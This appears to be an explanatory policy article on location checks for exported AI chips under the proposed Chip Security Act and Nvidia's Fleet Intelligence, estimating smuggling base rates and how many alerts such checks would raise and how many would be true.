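# How many alerts would AI chip location checks produce, and how many would be true?

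## What a location check tests and when it raises an alert

A location check tests whether an exported AI chip is still where its owner registered it. Members of the US Congress want such checks in order to catch chips that smugglers pass on to countries that may not buy them, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, has begun to require a version of them from some customers. Most chips are probably where they should be, so even an accurate check can raise many false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000,000 chips are under these checks (the "reference fleet") and that smugglers have diverted 0.3% of them, or 15,000. If a check clears 99.9% of the 4,985,000 lawful chips, it wrongly flags the other 0.1%, so every round of checks raises about 5,000 false alerts.

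Whether 5,000 false alerts is a lot depends on how much smuggling there is. If 15,000 chips are diverted and the check catches 90% of them, it produces 13,500 true alerts alongside the 5,000 false ones, so most alerts are true. If only 1,500 chips are diverted, the same check produces 1,350 true alerts and still about 5,000 false ones, so nearly four in five alerts are false.

### Which chips, and how they go astray

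The restricted chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models, especially Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Exporters need a licence for the advanced ones from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, as the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) explains. The restrictions are set by policy and change over time. In early December 2026, the reporter Maggie Eastland described Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced chip the company could ship to China, and only under licence. Nvidia could not ship its newer Blackwell chips there.

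Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that these rules forbid. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a recurring problem of chips leaving the United States legally and later travelling on to China. The sales chain makes this fairly easy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips pass from Nvidia or a server builder such as Dell, through a handful of large distributors, to a scattered network of small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore,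 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unusually high risk of diversion.

### How the delay-based check works

GPS looks like the obvious tool, and it can place a device to within a few metres. It is also easy to fool. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts the cost of faking GPS signals at as little as $200, and adds that satellite reception inside a data centre may be poor anyway. The study prefers to time messages. This is much cruder, with a precision somewhere between 10 and 1,000 km, but it is harder to fake, and it goes like this:

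1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, such as a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key unique to that chip and sends it back. Without the key no other machine can produce the signature, and because the number is new, a recording of an old reply is useless.
3. The server measures the time between challenge and reply.
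4. The verifier turns the time into a distance. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows the chip to be at most 100 km away.
5. The verifier draws a circle of that radius around the server and sees which places it contains. Other landmark servers add circles of their own, and the chip must be where they overlap.

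Suppose a chip's registered data centre is 50 km from the landmark server, and the nearest forbidden country begins 2,000 km from the server. If the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km from the server, so it cannot be in a forbidden country.

If the reply takes 30 milliseconds instead, the circle's radius grows to 3,000 km, and the circle includes both the registered building and a large area of the forbidden country. A signal to the registered building and back needs only half a millisecond. Smuggling would explain the other 29.5 milliseconds, but so would an internet provider that sends the traffic through a distant exchange, a congested line, or a busy machine that is slow to sign. The server measures only the total delay, which doesn't show which of these caused it. IAPS similarly notes that if a chip's usual delay suddenly changes, somebody may have moved the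 chip or the data centre may have changed its connection, and the regulator would have to look further.

A fast reply to a server far from the registered building would show that the chip is elsewhere. If a server 2,500 km from the building gets an answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of that server and so at least 2,100 km from where it should be. A very slow reply does not help, because a 200-millisecond reply only shows that the chip is within 20,000 km of the server, which covers the whole Earth.

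### Three possible results

A check can end with the location confirmed, not confirmed or contradicted.

A check confirms a chip's location when the evidence is consistent with the registered location and rules out the places of concern. The precision needed depends on what the check must show. IAPS treats showing that a chip is outside a given country as the narrower, anti-smuggling version of the problem. An uncertainty radius of 300 km is enough for this if the country is 2,000 km away, but it is far too large to show that the chip is in a particular building. A verifier who requires building-level proof will fail to confirm many lawful chips.

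A location is not confirmed when the reply is too slow or never arrives. A missing reply can have many innocent causes, since a chip answers only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is also when a smuggler might take them. They also cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, staff would replace 22,500 chips a year in the reference fleet, more than the 15,000 that smugglers have diverted in the illustration. Any of these causes could trigger a false alert if the check came before somebody updated the registry.

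A location is contradicted when there is positive evidence that the chip is not at its registered site, such as a fast reply to a landmark far from that site or an inspector's report of an empty rack. This is strong evidence that the chip is elsewhere but weaker evidence that moving it was illegal, because the owner may have moved it to another permitted site and forgotten to file the paperwork.

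Here, an alert means that a chip's location was either unconfirmed or contradicted. Counting only contradictions would reduce false alerts, but it would also miss most competent smugglers. Someone who has taken a chip to a forbidden country has no reason to let it answer a nearby landmark quickly, and can block the messages. The chip then looks the same as a lawful one with a bad connection, so a system that catches it will also raise alerts on lawful chips with bad connections.

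A check can also wrongly confirm a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with a private, uncongested fibre line can shorten the delay and make a chip seem closer than it is. This would fool a verifier who has shrunk the circle on the assumption that internet traffic is always slower than the cap of 100 km per millisecond, but not one who uses the cap itself. A radio link might beat even the cap, since signals travel about half again as fast through air as through glass. An intruder who takes over a landmark server can also fake the timings. Some evasion doesn't involve moving chips. The Standard describes Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, and a location check of those chips would raise no alert.

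### The terms

The table gives the vocabulary for everything that follows. The percentages in it match the reference fleet, and they are assumed values.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | One test of whether one chip is where its owner registered it | A server in Singapore times one signed reply from one GPU in Malaysia |
| Alert | A location check whose result does not support the registered location; true if the chip is a diverted one, false if it is not | The reply takes 30 milliseconds and the server cannot rule out a forbidden country |
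| Case | A group of alerts with one cause, which investigators examine together | A rerouted cable slows the replies of 800 GPUs in one hall: 800 alerts, one case |
| Sensitivity | The probability that a check of a diverted chip raises an alert | Of 1,000 diverted GPUs, 900 raise an alert: 90% |
| Specificity | The probability that a check of a chip that is not diverted raises no alert | Of 10,000 lawful GPUs, 9,990 raise no alert: 99.9% |
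| False-alert rate | The probability that a check of a chip that is not diverted raises an alert; one minus specificity | The remaining 10 of those 10,000 GPUs raise an alert: 0.1% |
| Precision | The share of alerts that are true, also called positive predictive value | Of 100 alerts, 73 concern diverted GPUs: 73% |

A false-alert rate of 0.1% means that one in a thousand lawful chips triggers an alert, not that one in a thousand alerts is false. The share of alerts that are true, called precision, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the fleet that smugglers have diverted. If the base rate is low enough, a vendor could truthfully advertise 99.9% specificity for a system whose alerts are mostly false.

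### Who checks what in early December 2026

The largest scheme with a published count is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, free software that the company introduced in 2025 to monitor data-centre GPUs. Martin reports that it monitors more than 100,000 of them. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds (specialised AI cloud providers) outside the United States to use the software, and that it would keep visiting customers' sites to check whether shipped products are still there. Nvidia plans to use the software to verify the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It has not said what happens to a provider that refuses or fails.

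It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes where a chip is. According to NVIDIA's post introducing the service, a small program on each host machine sends readings to the company's cloud. The GPU signs a set of measurements, and a verification service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Customers can get that result daily or on demand, but it only shows whether the chip is genuine and untampered with, so a genuine, untampered GPU in the wrong country would pass. Customers can also view their machines by the physical or cloud location in which they enrolled them, but the post describes no delay-based check and gives no error rate for location. Signed verification works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. Avellar and Grunewald report that NVIDIA has confirmed work on a check that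 times messages to its own servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell.

The tracked fleet, meaning the chips enrolled in location checks, is therefore far smaller today than the reference fleet of 5 million. Some of the 100,000 GPUs may never have left the United States, since the software's early users included the American cloud company Lambda. Even if all of them were lawfully abroad, a false-alert rate of 0.1% would produce 100 false alerts per round, which a few people could sort out by telephone.

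The Chip Security Act could bring numbers of that order. The bill would make the Commerce Department require some form of location check or inventory control on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By July it was on its way into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In November the Senate version contained it, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. Eastland then reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the final package. At that point the negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it.

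Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes, so earlier drafts are a fair guide to the content, though no more than that. The most detailed comes from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the bill's Republican sponsor in the House offered in June. It allows four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations, in which an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable confirms that all the chips are accounted for;
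- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server, which is the delay-based method;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The amendment sets no frequency or error standard for any of these. "Periodic" could mean every week or every third year, and the amendment doesn't tie "significant confidence" or "reliable verification" to a percentage. The Secretary would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement and could vary the mechanism by region and by company. The same law could therefore produce anything from almost no alerts, if a large cloud company signs one statement a year, to constant alerts, if every chip in a fleet of millions is pinged daily.

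Inspections produce fewer alerts, but people can deceive the inspectors. US prosecutors allege in a 2026 indictment, described by Avellar and Grunewald, that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro shipped equipment to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, and that a warned owner can rearrange the site before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point about detection is sound, because an inspection that the owner can prepare for has a lower sensitivity than a surprise visit.

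Avellar and Grunewald propose running delay-based checks constantly as a first screen, then using a video or on-site inspection when something looks odd. They estimate that the screen would cost under $1 million for the chips' firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, which is cheap enough to run it on every chip that can respond. The industry has disagreed over whether such tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account doesn't include a figure for how often a lawful chip would fail the check.

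## Turning smuggling estimates into a base rate

A forecast of alerts begins with the base rate, the diverted share of the tracked fleet. Forecasters can calculate it by dividing an estimate of smuggled chips by a count of chips, though both numbers are open to dispute. The result depends heavily on which chips are counted. A recent estimate puts smuggling to China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, about 6% of the capacity of the restricted Nvidia chips sold since 2022, and perhaps 23% of the capacity exported to countries other than China.

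### The published estimates

Early forecasts were low. In *AI chip smuggling into China* (October 2023), Grunewald and Aird expected only hundreds of restricted chips to reach China that year. They thought smugglers could move 5,500 in 2025 (95% interval 150 to 200,000) if they aimed for large quantities and governments took no new countermeasures. The two later estimates for 2025 described below both have medians above that interval.

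The standard estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its median is about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in several countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy in bulk and send part of the purchase to China. CNAS then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, and calculates the total. The spread of these totals gives the range.

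CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is in line with the median, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers can advertise the same chips, and sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, adds a similar simulation for 2025. Its median is 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000, and its total including earlier years is about 452,000. News of one court case, the Supermicro indictment, raised the 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000.

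The 660,000 figure comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counted in physical chips, the median is about 466,000, of which smugglers moved about 280,000 in 2025. The estimate covers chips and servers that physically entered China and excludes computing capacity that Chinese customers rent abroad, which is generally legal.

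| Source | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
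| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI converted CNAS's estimate into H100-equivalents and ChinaTalk's into a chip count. The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the median of the total, which is normal for skewed distributions.

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch AI built half of its model on the CNAS method, and all three rely on much the same news reports. If those reports misrepresent the trade, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

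Documented cases are far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips. Together, the purchases and shipments come to roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's total. C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents named outright and considers its count almost certainly too low, so its findings don't contradict Epoch AI's total.

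Nvidia has denied that smugglers are getting GPUs into China, according to Lawfare, which contrasted the denial with a documentary in which the journalist Steve Burke traced a smuggling chain from end to end. A base rate of zero is hard to defend, because one plea deal alone covers 1,776 H100s that Epoch AI lists as believed to have reached China. But most of the large totals rest on allegations that no court has yet tested.

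### Two routes to one total

Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the lawful supply chain and then resold in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

The diversion route starts with a database of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The size of the increase depends on the detection rate, which is the share of diverted computing capacity that prosecutors and reporters have uncovered, not the sensitivity of a location check.

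A simplified version of the sum shows how much depends on it:

1. The alleged cases come to 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about 250,000 of these, and Epoch AI gives a range for how much of each reached China. Taking the middle of both ranges leaves about 190,000 in all.
3. Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which leaves about 150,000.
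4. If those 150,000 are a quarter of what smugglers moved, the total is 600,000. If they are a tenth, it is 1.5 million. If they are 80%, it is only 190,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation of this route has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, from 80% to 10%, moves the estimate across nearly all of that interval.

The evidence for the detection rate is thin. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by studies of tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching one repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it is an argument from analogy. The report also gives two different ranges, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. With 60% as the upper limit, the lowest total in the simplified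 sum would be 250,000 instead of 190,000.

The total is also sensitive to individual cases. If none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China, the total in the simplified sum would fall from 600,000 to about 430,000.

The resale route starts from the grey market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and vendors have to be visible enough for customers to find them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. For example, about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through this market and the rest go to buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. A few very large vendors could push the real figure much higher, so this route has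 the wider interval, 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a median of 700,000.

Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion, and the resulting interval is narrower than either simulation's. Some of this precision is an artefact, because averaging two sets of random draws narrows the spread regardless of how good the evidence is, and the two simulations share several cases. It would be safer to treat the true uncertainty as wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

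None of these models covers 2026, and smuggling could rise or fall that year. Prosecutors have broken up several large operations. US rules have also allowed licensed sales of the H200 to China since January 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that these sales could reach perhaps one million chips. A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for them. But Blackwell chips remain forbidden, and by 2025 they made up about half of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's model. Smuggling also rose after the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, so it responds to what buyers can get legally. If smugglers kept up the 2025 pace, the total would reach about 750,000 chips by the end of 2026.

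### What to divide by

Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025. Other counts are lower. ChinaTalk cites 20 million, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives more than 15 million. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table adds up to 18.1 million H100-equivalents, or 20.7 million physical chips, but the table's Nvidia data stop in late October 2025. The counts probably differ mostly because they cover different dates, since the world's stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI.

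Much of this stock has little to do with smuggling. It includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, chips that Huawei makes in China, and weaker Nvidia models that Chinese companies bought legally. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest American data-centre operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In its ownership data, it assumes that none of the chips credited to these companies ended up with smugglers. Most smuggled chips seem to have passed through companies that assemble servers or through smaller cloud companies in Asia.

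If we count only the Nvidia models that smugglers want (the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300), sales in the Epoch AI table come to 7.7 million chips, or 11.0 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips are about 6% of the total by either measure. The true share is slightly lower because the smuggling estimate runs to the end of December, while the sales data stop two months earlier.

The smuggled chips probably came from an even narrower pool of buyers. Epoch AI estimates that roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity belongs to buyers other than the five big American companies, Elon Musk's xAI, the large cloud company CoreWeave and lawful Chinese buyers. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of the world's stock, so that quarter is somewhat more than 3 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about 20% of it.

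Location checks, however, are mainly for chips abroad, and there is little good data on how many there are. IFP puts roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives the only breakdown by country, and it is rough: 75% for the United States, 15% for China, under 5% for the European Union and 5% for all other countries. This leaves about 10%, or 2.2 million H100-equivalents, outside the United States and China. The smuggled chips were mostly exported to such countries before they disappeared, so it makes sense to add them back, which brings the total to about 2.9 million.

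That last figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. MUFG's shares describe the computing capacity each country controls, which may be located elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%, a third of MUFG's figure. Ownership figures don't show where the chips are either, because American companies commonly build data centres in other countries, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes.

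| Denominator | Size in H100-equivalents | Smuggled share if the total is 660,000 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 22 million | 3% |
| Restricted Nvidia models sold since 2022 | 11 million | 6% |
| Nvidia chips outside the largest known owners | a little over 3 million | about 20% |
| Chips exported to countries other than China | 2.9 million | about 23% |

The rate rises nearly eightfold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the 90% interval of the smuggling estimate spans only a factor of five and a half. The choice of stock figure can therefore change the base rate more than uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips does.

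The base rate of a tracked fleet is the number of diverted chips enrolled in location checks divided by the total number of enrolled chips. None of the four rates measures this. Published figures can only suggest a plausible size for it, and there are several ways to misuse them.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

Each alert concerns one chip, regardless of its computing power. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an A100 as about a third of one, but each chip sends one reply to a landmark server and can trigger one alert per round of checks.

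Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips gives a base rate of 9% in a fleet of 5,000,000 chips. Using its figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents instead gives 13%, which is too high because the fleet is counted in chips. This error grows as smugglers move to newer models. The average smuggled chip equaled about one H100-equivalent in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025.

Even specialists sometimes treat a count of chips as a count of H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk did this with the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips, reasoning that smugglers mostly took H100s and H200s that year. Epoch AI reads the same CNAS model as about one-third A100s, which lowers the estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

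Estimates of how much smuggling helps Chinese AI companies should use H100-equivalents, since 1,000 stolen B200s would help them more than 1,000 stolen A100s, even though both would produce the same number of alerts.

### Stock and flow

The 466,000 chips are the total that smugglers built up over two years, and the 280,000 are the number they added in 2025. The base rate is the total number of diverted chips in the fleet divided by the size of the fleet, because a round of checks can find every diverted chip, no matter when it went missing. The yearly diversion rate is the share of the tracked fleet that smugglers newly divert in a year, so its calculation uses the number added that year.

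Mixing them can produce very different percentages. Nvidia sold about 3 million units of its restricted models in the first ten months of 2025. Dividing the 466,000 by those sales gives over 15%, while dividing the 280,000 by them gives about 9%, or about 8% using full-year sales. Neither percentage is a base rate, though the second is a rough measure of how much of the new supply leaked.

In a new fleet, the stock of diverted chips starts near zero and grows as smugglers divert chips. If an inspector confirms all 5,000,000 chips on the first day and smugglers then divert 15,000 a year at a steady pace, the base rate is 0.075% after three months and 0.3% after a year. It reaches 0.6% after two years if nobody finds the missing chips or removes them from the register. With the same amount of smuggling, if investigators resolve each diversion within a month, only about 1,250 diverted chips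 are in the fleet at any time and the base rate stays at 0.025%.

Some of the 466,000 chips will also have stopped working by now. These still count toward the total ever smuggled, but the base rate should include them only if they are still on the register.

A stock figure also needs a date, because the world's stock is growing so fast. If it tripled again in 2026 and smugglers added the same computing capacity as in 2025, the smuggled share would fall from 3% to under 2%, even though there would be far more smuggled chips.

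### Chips that never joined the fleet

The 3% figure covers all the world's chips, and a tracked fleet isn't a random sample of them. Many smuggled chips may never have been in a tracked fleet. If a government enrolled only chips exported after a certain date, every chip smuggled before that date would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and the base rate would start at zero however much smuggling there had been.

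The age of the chips also lowers the base rate, because Nvidia's signed verification works only on Blackwell and newer chips. In Epoch AI's model, almost all the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers or older A100s, and about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. That leaves roughly 140,000 smuggled chips, or 30% of the total, that such a system could in principle have enrolled. If all of them had joined a fleet of 5,000,000, the base rate would be 2.8%, compared with 9% when every smuggled chip is counted.

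Smugglers also choose which chips to divert. A broker who can get either a tracked or an untracked Blackwell will pay more for the untracked one, so diversion should shift towards chips outside the fleet while they are available.

But a tracked fleet can also be riskier than the world's stock of chips. Most of that stock is in American data centres, whose owners have little reason to sell to smugglers. A scheme that covered only small cloud companies in south-east Asia would leave out most of those chips, and its base rate could be well above 3%. The 20% and 23% in the table above show how high the rate might go if the scheme enrolled chips before smugglers got hold of them. So a forecaster can't simply correct the world rate downwards, but needs to know which chips the scheme enrols and when.

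### What smugglers do once checks begin

The published totals all describe a time when hardly any exported chips were under location checks. Using them to predict future alerts assumes that smugglers will go on as before, although the checks are meant to stop them. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird made their forecast conditional on no new countermeasures. A prediction of alerts in 2028 based on a 2025 figure should include the same condition.

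No one knows how large the deterrent effect would be, but there are reasons to think it would be large. A smuggler who diverts a tracked chip risks exposing the exporter and the companies along the chain, which is partly why CNAS recommends location checks. Chinese companies also have legal alternatives to smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that they can already use about 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, more than twice its estimate of the number smuggled into China.

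However, Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so smuggling can still be worth some extra trouble. Diversion would also recover if people realized that nobody followed up on the alerts. Deterrent effects of 50% and 90% are therefore both assumptions.

Random inspections could replace such assumptions with data. Grunewald and Aird proposed a register of exported chips that would make these inspections possible. If inspectors visited 1,000 randomly chosen chips and the base rate was 3%, they would expect to find about 30 missing. At 0.3% they would expect three, and at 0.03% they would most likely find none. They would need to check about 10,000 chips to tell 0.3% from 0.03% with any confidence. In practice they would need more, because smugglers tend to take whole servers or shipments, so the missing chips are clustered.

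### Three base rates for the reference fleet

Unless stated otherwise, every calculation uses the reference fleet of 5,000,000 chips, with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alert rate. This fleet is illustrative and probably larger than the whole supply outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. That supply, 2.2 million H100-equivalents, would be only about 1.5 million chips at the average computing power of the restricted Nvidia models.

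Because the base rate is so uncertain, the calculations use three values, each a tenth of the one before.

| Base rate | Diverted chips | Lawful chips | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 150,000 | 4,850,000 | The tracked fleet has the same share of diverted chips as the world's stock |
| 0.3% | 15,000 | 4,985,000 | 90% of that diversion is absent from the fleet |
| 0.03% | 1,500 | 4,998,500 | 99% of that diversion is absent from the fleet |

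The 3% comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled share of world computing capacity, which is an imperfect substitute for the smuggled share of the fleet being checked. It is a plausible round number, close to the 2.8% that would result if every smuggled Blackwell had joined the fleet. The share could be higher in a fleet made up of high-risk customers, or in an ordinary fleet if the true smuggling total is near the top of its interval.

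In the two lower cases, the enrolled fleet contains less diversion because the checks deter some of it and some involves chips that were never enrolled. These effects multiply. If half of all diversion involves unenrolled chips and the checks deter 80% of the rest, a tenth of the total remains in the fleet, which is the 0.3% case. If 90% involves unenrolled chips and the checks deter 90% of the rest, a hundredth remains, which is the 0.03% case.

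Deterrence and diversion outside the fleet have the same effect on the number of alerts, but the difference matters for policy. Deterrence means fewer chips reach China, while diversion outside the fleet means just as many get through undetected. A fleet with 1,500 diverted chips could mean that a country has almost ended smuggling or that its smugglers have learned which chips to avoid.

The default rate is 0.3%. A new fleet of tracked chips would probably start with few diverted chips, and some later smuggling would probably shift to untracked ones, so 3% looks high for the fleet's early years. The rate would be as low as 0.03% only if the checks deterred nearly everyone, investigations were very quick, or smugglers hardly ever took tracked chips.

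## Expected alerts from one round of checks

A verifier that checks every chip in the reference fleet once should expect about 18,500 alerts, of which 73% would be true. That percentage depends heavily on how many chips smugglers have diverted. It would be 96.5% with ten times as many diverted chips and 21.3% with a tenth as many.

### The calculation

Diverted and lawful chips have different chances of raising an alert, so the forecaster has to count them separately:

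- True alerts = fleet × base rate × sensitivity
- False alerts = fleet × (1 − base rate) × false-alert rate
- Precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

For the reference fleet, with its default base rate of 0.3%, the calculation goes like this:

1. Smugglers have diverted 5,000,000 × 0.003 = 15,000 chips, which leaves 4,985,000 lawful ones.
2. The check catches 90% of the diverted chips, so there are 15,000 × 0.9 = 13,500 true alerts. It misses the other 1,500.
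3. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful chips, so there are 4,985,000 × 0.001 = 4,985 false alerts.
4. That makes 18,485 alerts in all, and the precision is 13,500 ÷ 18,485 = 73.0%.

A diverted chip is 900 times as likely as a lawful one to raise an alert (90% against 0.1%). But there are 332 lawful chips for every diverted one, so more than a quarter of the alerts are false.

The remaining 4,981,515 chips pass. Smugglers have diverted 1,500 of these, so the chance that a given chip was diverted falls from 3 in 1,000 before the check to 3 in 10,000 after it passes.

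All these figures are averages over many rounds. They hold even if chips tend to fail together, but the count in a single round can then be far from the average. Suppose the fleet sits in 1,000 data centres of 5,000 chips each, and the only false alerts come from network faults that affect a whole data centre. If each data centre has a 0.1% chance of such a fault in any round, the average is still about 5,000 false alerts. But more than a third of rounds would have none, and about a quarter would have 10,000 or more.

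### Precision at different base rates

The 0.1% false-alert rate is also an assumption, so the table varies it from 0.01% to 1%. The columns show the three base rates for the reference fleet, and sensitivity stays at 90%. Each cell gives the precision, followed by the number of false alerts.

| False-alert rate | Base rate 3% (135,000 true alerts) | Base rate 0.3% (13,500 true alerts) | Base rate 0.03% (1,350 true alerts) |
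|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6% (48,500 false) | 21.3% (49,850 false) | 2.6% (49,985 false) |
| 0.1% | 96.5% (4,850 false) | 73.0% (4,985 false) | 21.3% (4,999 false) |
| 0.01% | 99.6% (485 false) | 96.4% (499 false) | 73.0% (500 false) |

The number of false alerts hardly changes along a row, because nearly the whole fleet is lawful in every case. Precision falls from left to right because there are fewer diverted chips to find. In the worst cell, investigators would have to check 38 alerts for each diverted chip they found.

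If location checks deter smugglers, the base rate falls and a larger share of the alerts is false, so a scheme's precision can fall even though the checks are doing what Congress wants. But low precision doesn't prove that the checks are working, since smugglers may only have switched to untracked chips.

The table assumes that sensitivity and the false-alert rate stay the same whatever the base rate is. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) cites a review of 416 medical studies in which tests tended to have lower specificity, meaning a higher false-alert rate, where the disease was more common, while their sensitivity barely changed. With chips, the larger problem may be a drop in sensitivity. Checks would probably deter careless smugglers first, and those who remained would be better at faking a location. If sensitivity fell to 50% at a base rate of 0.03%, there would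 be 750 true alerts and 4,999 false ones, and precision would be 13% instead of 21%.

### The odds form

The odds that an alert is true are the number of true alerts divided by the number of false ones. Writing out both numbers gives:

(fleet × base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (fleet × (1 − base rate) × false-alert rate)

The fleet size appears above and below the line, so it cancels. What remains is a product of two ratios:

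**odds that an alert is true = odds of diversion × (sensitivity ÷ false-alert rate)**

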